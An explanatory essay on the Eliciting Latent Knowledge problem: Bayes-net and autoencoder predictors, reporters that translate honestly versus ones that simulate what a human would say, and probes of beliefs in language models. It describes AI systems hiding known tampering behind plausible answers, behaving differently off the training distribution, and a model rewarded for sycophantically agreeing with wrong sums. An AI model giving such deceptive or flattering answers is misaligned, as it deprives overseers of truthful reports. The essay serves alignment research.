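The weather reporter and the vault's predictor both have named variables, with a table of probabilities for each. A trained neural network contains only long lists of numbers, and the people who question it don't reason with probability tables. Christiano and colleagues expect any model that developers actually train to reason messily, using rules of thumb, different methods for different situations, and perhaps algorithms nobody has thought of.

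They still defend the Bayes net as a test case, partly because they expect messy predictors to pose the same difficulties and new ones. They would also find it odd if a method produced honest reporters for messy predictors but failed for a Bayes net, where we can at least write down what an honest reporter would do. But messiness might change the model size at which a method fails. In their simplified example, a method that works for Bayes nets with up to 10^9 parameters might work for a messy AI with up to 10^12, because most of the messy AI's parameters don't belong to one unified model of the world.

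The argument from oddness seems the weaker of the two. A method might work on real networks because of some regularity they all share, which a Bayes net invented by the breaker may lack.

A solution wouldn't have to involve Bayes nets. Developers would train an ordinary neural network, possibly a language model. The question is whether their loss function would still produce honest answers if the network forecast by something like inference in a Bayes net. An earlier version of the ARC report also covered other test cases, such as predictors that make logical deductions, and Christiano and colleagues found that none of them changed the situation. Their arguments carry over directly to richer probabilistic models. Christiano and colleagues are less sure about models that don't use probabilities, but expect the basic idea to apply there too.

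### A predictor with a latent vector

An appendix describes a predictor closer to one that developers could train. No real system can list a probability for every possible video, since even a million black-or-white pixels allow 2^1,000,000 of them. The appendix therefore uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that summarizes a situation in a list of numbers, the latent vector z, and generates the video from that summary. It has three parts:

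- The prediction model takes the first part of the video and the actions, and gives probabilities for z.
- The posterior model also takes the second part of the video, and gives revised probabilities for z.
- The observation model takes one value of z and gives probabilities for the second part of the video.

The training loss is the sum of two terms. One measures how far the revised probabilities for z are from the predicted ones. The other measures how improbable the actual video was, given z.

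Suppose z has only two possible values, one for a safe diamond and one for a theft in plain view, and the prediction model gives each 50%. The video then shows an empty pedestal, and the posterior model puts 100% on theft. Going from 50% to 100% adds 1 bit to the loss. If the observation model gives this exact video a probability of 1/4 after a theft, the video adds another 2 bits, for a total of 3 bits. If the posterior model had stayed at 50%, the first term would be zero. But half the time z would stand for a safe diamond, and the observation model might then give the video a probability of only 1/1,024, which would add 10 bits. The average loss would be 6 bits. Training therefore pushes the posterior model to put high probability on what happened.

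Calculating the second term requires drawing z from the posterior model. The published pseudocode draws it from the prediction model, apparently by mistake. With that pseudocode, the posterior model would affect only the first term, and would do best by ignoring the second part of the video.

During training, the reporter receives a question and one value of z drawn from the posterior model. The direct translator applies its translation functions to z, which is a list of numbers instead of named variables. The human simulator uses z to reconstruct the video and imitates a person watching it. It also has to recover the first part of the video and the actions from z, because the pseudocode gives it only the question and z.

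The penalties on reporters carry over too. To penalize a reporter for using variables that come late, developers would give it the random numbers from which the network builds z, instead of z itself. The network generates z one number at a time, and each number depends on the earlier ones, so a reporter that needs a late number must recompute those before it, which increases its penalty. Christiano and colleagues think some penalties look significantly more plausible in this setting, but they believe essentially the same counterexamples apply.

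### Predictors that learn and plan

A Bayes net keeps the same variables from one forecast to the next, but a capable network might create new ones while making a forecast. Christiano and colleagues call this learned optimization, in which the trained model itself runs a search or a training process. They were very uncertain whether translating between two fixed models made up 50% of the remaining difficulty or only 5%.

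Suppose the predictor encounters an unfamiliar lock and trains a small model of it to speed up its forecast. The predictor may represent whether the lock is open only inside that small model. A fixed list of translation functions can't handle every such model, because the next forecast may produce one with different variables. To answer honestly, the reporter would have to solve the original problem again on a smaller scale, by training an inner reporter that translates from the lock model.

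The network could instead train an inner reporter to answer as a person would. Christiano and colleagues call this the meta-human-simulator. Developers use a special training method because they want honest answers, but a network trained only to match labels has no obvious reason to use the same method internally.

The predictor already solves a learning problem for each forecast, so adding an honest inner reporter would take little extra computation if training honest reporters generally takes little. But if the method relies on human labels, nobody can supply them in the middle of a forecast, and this may be a bigger obstacle than computation. The reporter would need to have learned enough about people to do without the labels.

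Christiano and colleagues have three tentative ideas. Developers could train the system to point out its inner learning process to people. Those people would apply the honest method to it and use the results to label harder questions. Developers could also demand evidence with each answer. For example, if being the fastest function that answers the training questions well is a sign of honesty, the inner reporter would have to pass the same test. Or they might find a method that carries over to inner reporters by itself, though this doesn't seem particularly plausible for any of the penalties in the ARC report.

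Planning adds another difficulty. A predictor might use an inner model to choose which calculations to do on a scratchpad. Information could then be in the inner model, in the program running on the scratchpad, or in both. A system that reasons about how to achieve a low loss may also recognize situations that could never have appeared in training. Its answers in those situations can't affect its training loss, so good answers in training are little evidence of how it will answer there. Christiano and colleagues expect that their practical suggestions will almost certainly fail for large enough models of this kind.

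### A model of people inside the predictor

In the two-net model, the human simulator includes its own copy of the human's net. But a real predictor might already contain a good model of people that the reporter could reuse, as in Christiano's earlier post on question answering. Christiano and colleagues think this is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and reporter together.

Reuse makes the simulator much shorter. In the invented example of a length penalty, the simulator took 60,000 bits, including 50,000 for the human's net and 8,000 for inference. If the predictor already contains both, and 1,000 bits are enough to locate them, the simulator takes only 3,000 bits. A translator for 20 concepts is then shorter only if it averages fewer than 150 bits per concept, compared with 3,000 without reuse.

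The ARC report sets this case aside. Even if developers could stop the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people, the reporter could build its own, and the result might still be simpler than an honest translation. Preventing that would require penalizing something other than complexity, and that penalty would probably work against reuse too. The case without reuse also needs fewer assumptions and applies to predictors in any domain. These are good reasons to set reuse aside when analyzing the worst case, but in practice reuse could lead training to favor the simulator long before translation becomes very complicated.

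Under the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors, a model of people inside the predictor gives the translator no advantage over the human simulator. Both reporters fully describe how people answer questions, so both get the same reward for this part. The translator would have to make up for its extra length with information about the rest of the predictor.

### People who don't calculate posteriors

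The human in the model calculates without error from what she sees. Christiano and colleagues accept that real people don't have Bayes nets in their heads and that different people understand different things. When several people each label the cases they understand best, "the human's net" means an informal combination of what they all know. Anyone who thinks the model leaves out something important about human learning can ask the breaker for a test case that includes it, but Christiano and colleagues don't expect the result to change.

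The labeller's inexact reasoning affects which simulator training favours. The one-camera vault had 10,000 training questions, including 500 about thefts with a visible glitch. Suppose that in 50 of these the glitch comes in the last second of the video, when the labeller has always stopped paying attention, so she writes "yes". Exact inference in her net and the direct translator both give "no" for a glitch, so each disagrees with those 50 labels. A reporter that copies her lapse in attention matches all 10,000 labels. Training would therefore favour a simulation of the actual labeller over both the honest reporter and a simulation of her doing exact inference.

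Her answers may also depend on how someone asks. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, point out that people convert vague beliefs into numbers and actions imperfectly, that the way they are asked affects the result, and that the numbers don't follow the rules of probability. So there may be no single posterior for a simulator to reproduce, and it would have to predict a separate answer for each wording of a question. This is less of a problem for the direct translator, as long as the question is about something definite, like a diamond on a pedestal.

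### When a predictor knows the answer

In a small Bayes net we can see which variable represents the theft. In a neural network, someone has to argue that the information is there. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a network "knows" and don't expect one until someone solves the problem. They do list signs that together make a strong case that a network gave one answer while knowing a better one:

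- The question clearly refers to something in the real world, in this case and in all the relevant training examples.
- The two answers are very different.
- The thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand.
- The network can predict how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases, and answers correctly when people can check.
- The thing matters to the network's original task, so that a different state of affairs would call for a different forecast.
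- Some feature of the network's computation reliably tracks the thing, and the network has a lower loss because of this.
- In the case at hand, that feature leads to a forecast that does much better than it would if the wrong answer were true.

The list fits some questions about the vault better than others. In the attack on the camera's memory, the screen shows a clean picture of a diamond. If the thief took the diamond without tampering, the camera would show an empty pedestal, so the predictor needs information about tampering to forecast the video correctly. The last sign is therefore present for the question about tampering. It is missing for the question about the diamond, because once the memory is corrupted, the video is the same whether the diamond is in the van or on its pedestal, and information about its location doesn't improve the forecast.

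That doesn't prove the predictor lacks the information, because none of the signs is necessary. Christiano and colleagues rely on human judgment to settle such cases, and say the counterexamples they had found didn't depend on borderline cases.

### Looking for beliefs in language models

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a philosophy paper, proposes four similar requirements for calling something inside a language model a belief. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right where we would expect the model to be right. Coherence means that it follows the rules of logic and probability, and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence. Uniformity means that it works the same way across subjects, so that a method for reading beliefs about cities also works for numbers.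 Use means that it helps determine what the model outputs, which is similar to the requirement that the feature lowers the network's loss.

Researchers look for such representations with probes, small separate models that are trained to predict from a network's internal state whether the network treats a sentence as true. Earlier probes had scored well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein showed that these probes weren't detecting truth by testing them on negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

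Coherence can't identify truth by itself either. Herrmann and Levinstein note that "most Westerners believe this" can also satisfy their coherence tests. A probe that found this property would be a kind of human simulator. It could also be accurate on any test set limited to settled facts, where truth and common belief agree. The requirement of use wouldn't necessarily exclude it, because representing what people believe would help a network predict human writing.

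*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) applied the four standards to classifiers trained on the internal activity of small language models. The models answered questions about whether they, other language models or humans have subjective experiences, and the classifiers estimated whether the models internally treated their answers as true. The classifiers only partly satisfied the coherence standard.

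Herrmann and Levinstein wanted to look inside language models because they thought the models' behaviour was too limited to reveal beliefs. Smolin and Wilder used only behaviour. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in a game of hidden roles was the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average. They asked for 16 outputs for each case: one numerical probability, two ratings and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They then estimated a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others.

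The statistical model is itself a small Bayes net, with one latent variable and an arrow from it to each output. For highly capable models, it put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second latent variable did not detectably improve its predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone accounted for over 90% of the predictive performance.

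Less capable models were harder to predict, and their decisions depended more on the wording. One set of questions presented the same decision in three ways. The model was told to act if the probability was above one third, told that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. Someone who only cares about the average result would act above a probability of one third in all three. Weaker models often had to be more confident to act when the question was about a bet, but such effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

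These results make it more reasonable to describe a capable language model as having a degree of belief, but they don't show where the belief is inside the network. They also don't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. After the attack on the camera's memory, a human simulator would give a 99.98% probability that the diamond was safe, bet on it, and advise against sending a guard, and a single probability would predict all of these answers.

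Smolin and Wilder also found that a belief can be more a property of a single run than of the model. They had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A reporter for such a model would therefore have to read the model's state after the reasoning in a particular run, whereas the vault's predictor has only one posterior for each set of evidence.

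### From variables to reasons

Researchers who study how networks compute their outputs might hope to find a neuron that represents the diamond and read the answer from it. Christiano and colleagues think this could work when a concept has such a simple location. In the hard cases, a human concept is a very complicated function of the network's internal state, perhaps more complicated than the predictor itself. With an interpretation that complicated, researchers can easily find the structure they are looking for even when the network lacks it, as happened when Sutter and colleagues trained maps on networks with random parameters.

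This is one advantage of asking instead why a reporter's answers are consistent. Christiano and colleagues tentatively think of a reason as a way to verify that the answers will probably be consistent. The least informative reason is that someone ran the whole system on many inputs and found no contradictions. A better reason might connect a few parts of the computation and show how they make the answers consistent.

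Developers could prefer consistency that comes from the predictor, but Christiano and colleagues couldn't say how to define this. Developers could also prefer consistency that has a short explanation. The human simulator's consistency might take longer to explain, because the explanation would have to cover both why the videos show the patterns people expect and how human inference turns those patterns into a consistent story.

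A third proposal treats a reporter's honesty as a hypothesis. Suppose one candidate reporter in a million correctly matches the predictor's model to the human's. Before trusting a reporter, developers would want an explanation for its consistency that is more than a million times as likely to be found for a correct match as for a random reporter. A human simulator should fail this test because its search for consistent stories already explains its consistency.

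The Alignment Research Center's later work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which the glider example illustrated, also starts from reasons. A reason can refer to any event in a computation, so the approach doesn't require first finding a variable in the network for each human concept. But it needs a definition of a reason that works for a large network.

### Training reporters in practice

Christiano and colleagues also describe what they would do if someone gave them a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters, with different penalties, sources of labels and network designs, and treat a plan as unsafe if any reporter reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails later is probably doing something like human simulation. So when reporters disagree, one that gives an alarming answer a person wouldn't have given deserves more trust, even if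 it is outnumbered.

Relying on several reporters stops working if training rewards them for alarming answers or for disagreeing. It also requires at least one reporter to report the problem. If each of ten reporters had an independent 30% chance of being honest, at least one would be honest 97% of the time. But their chances aren't independent, because all ten read the same predictor. If honest translation from it is very complicated, they could easily all become human simulators.

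*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* includes two small experiments motivated by the distinction between direct translators and human simulators. In one, the researchers trained a language model on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant. When they later asked for unbiased writing, an AI judge rated 64.8% of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The original model, which had seen none of the slanted articles, scored 82.0%.

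In the other experiment, a language model checked simple sums and received rewards for agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong. The researchers stated in each prompt how much the evaluator favoured agreement. When they later specified an evaluator who didn't favour agreement at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without this information. Three of the nine training runs did not overcome the original model's tendency to agree.

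Neither experiment used a Bayes net or trained a separate reporter to read a network's internal state. A person could also check every sum, while nobody can make such a check in the vault once the camera's memory is corrupt.
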